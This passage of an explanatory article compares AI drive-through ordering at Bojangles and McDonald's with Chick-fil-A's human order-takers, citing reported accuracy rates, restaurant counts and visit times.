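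Bojangles had Bo-Linda at about 200 restaurants at the time of the January 2025 visits, and at more than 400 later that year, according to The Next Web. Hi Auto says its system handles more than 100 million orders a year at around 1,000 restaurants, including those of other chains. These figures show that restaurants are willing to use the system at scale, but they don't measure its current accuracy. The visits in which 78% of Bojangles' orders were right took place nearly two years ago, and the 2026 study didn't include the chain.

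McDonald's ended a test of automated ordering with IBM in 2024 and now works with Google on AI systems, Fortune (2026) reports. Its new restaurant system, ArchIQ, will take drive-through orders, track stock and weigh bags before they leave the window, with a US rollout starting in 2027, according to PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026).

Tracking stock could prevent some handoffs caused by unavailable items. Weighing the bag should catch a missing burger, but only if the system recorded the order correctly. If it recorded fifty nuggets instead of fifteen, a bag with fifty will have the expected weight.

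Chick-fil-A will continue to have employees take drive-thru orders. Its chief executive, Andrew Cathy, regards human interaction as central to the chain's hospitality, as Betz reports in *Chick-fil-A rules out AI drive-thru ordering* (2026). In Intouch Insight's 2025 study, 98% of shoppers at Chick-fil-A were satisfied, although their visits took 7 minutes and 6 seconds on average, the longest average among the 13 chains studied.

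The long visits partly reflect long queues. Shoppers found an average of 2.7 cars ahead of them at Chick-fil-A, compared with 1.2 across the study, and the chain had the shortest time per car. Its accuracy was 87%, the same as the study average, so about one order in eight was wrong even with a person taking it.
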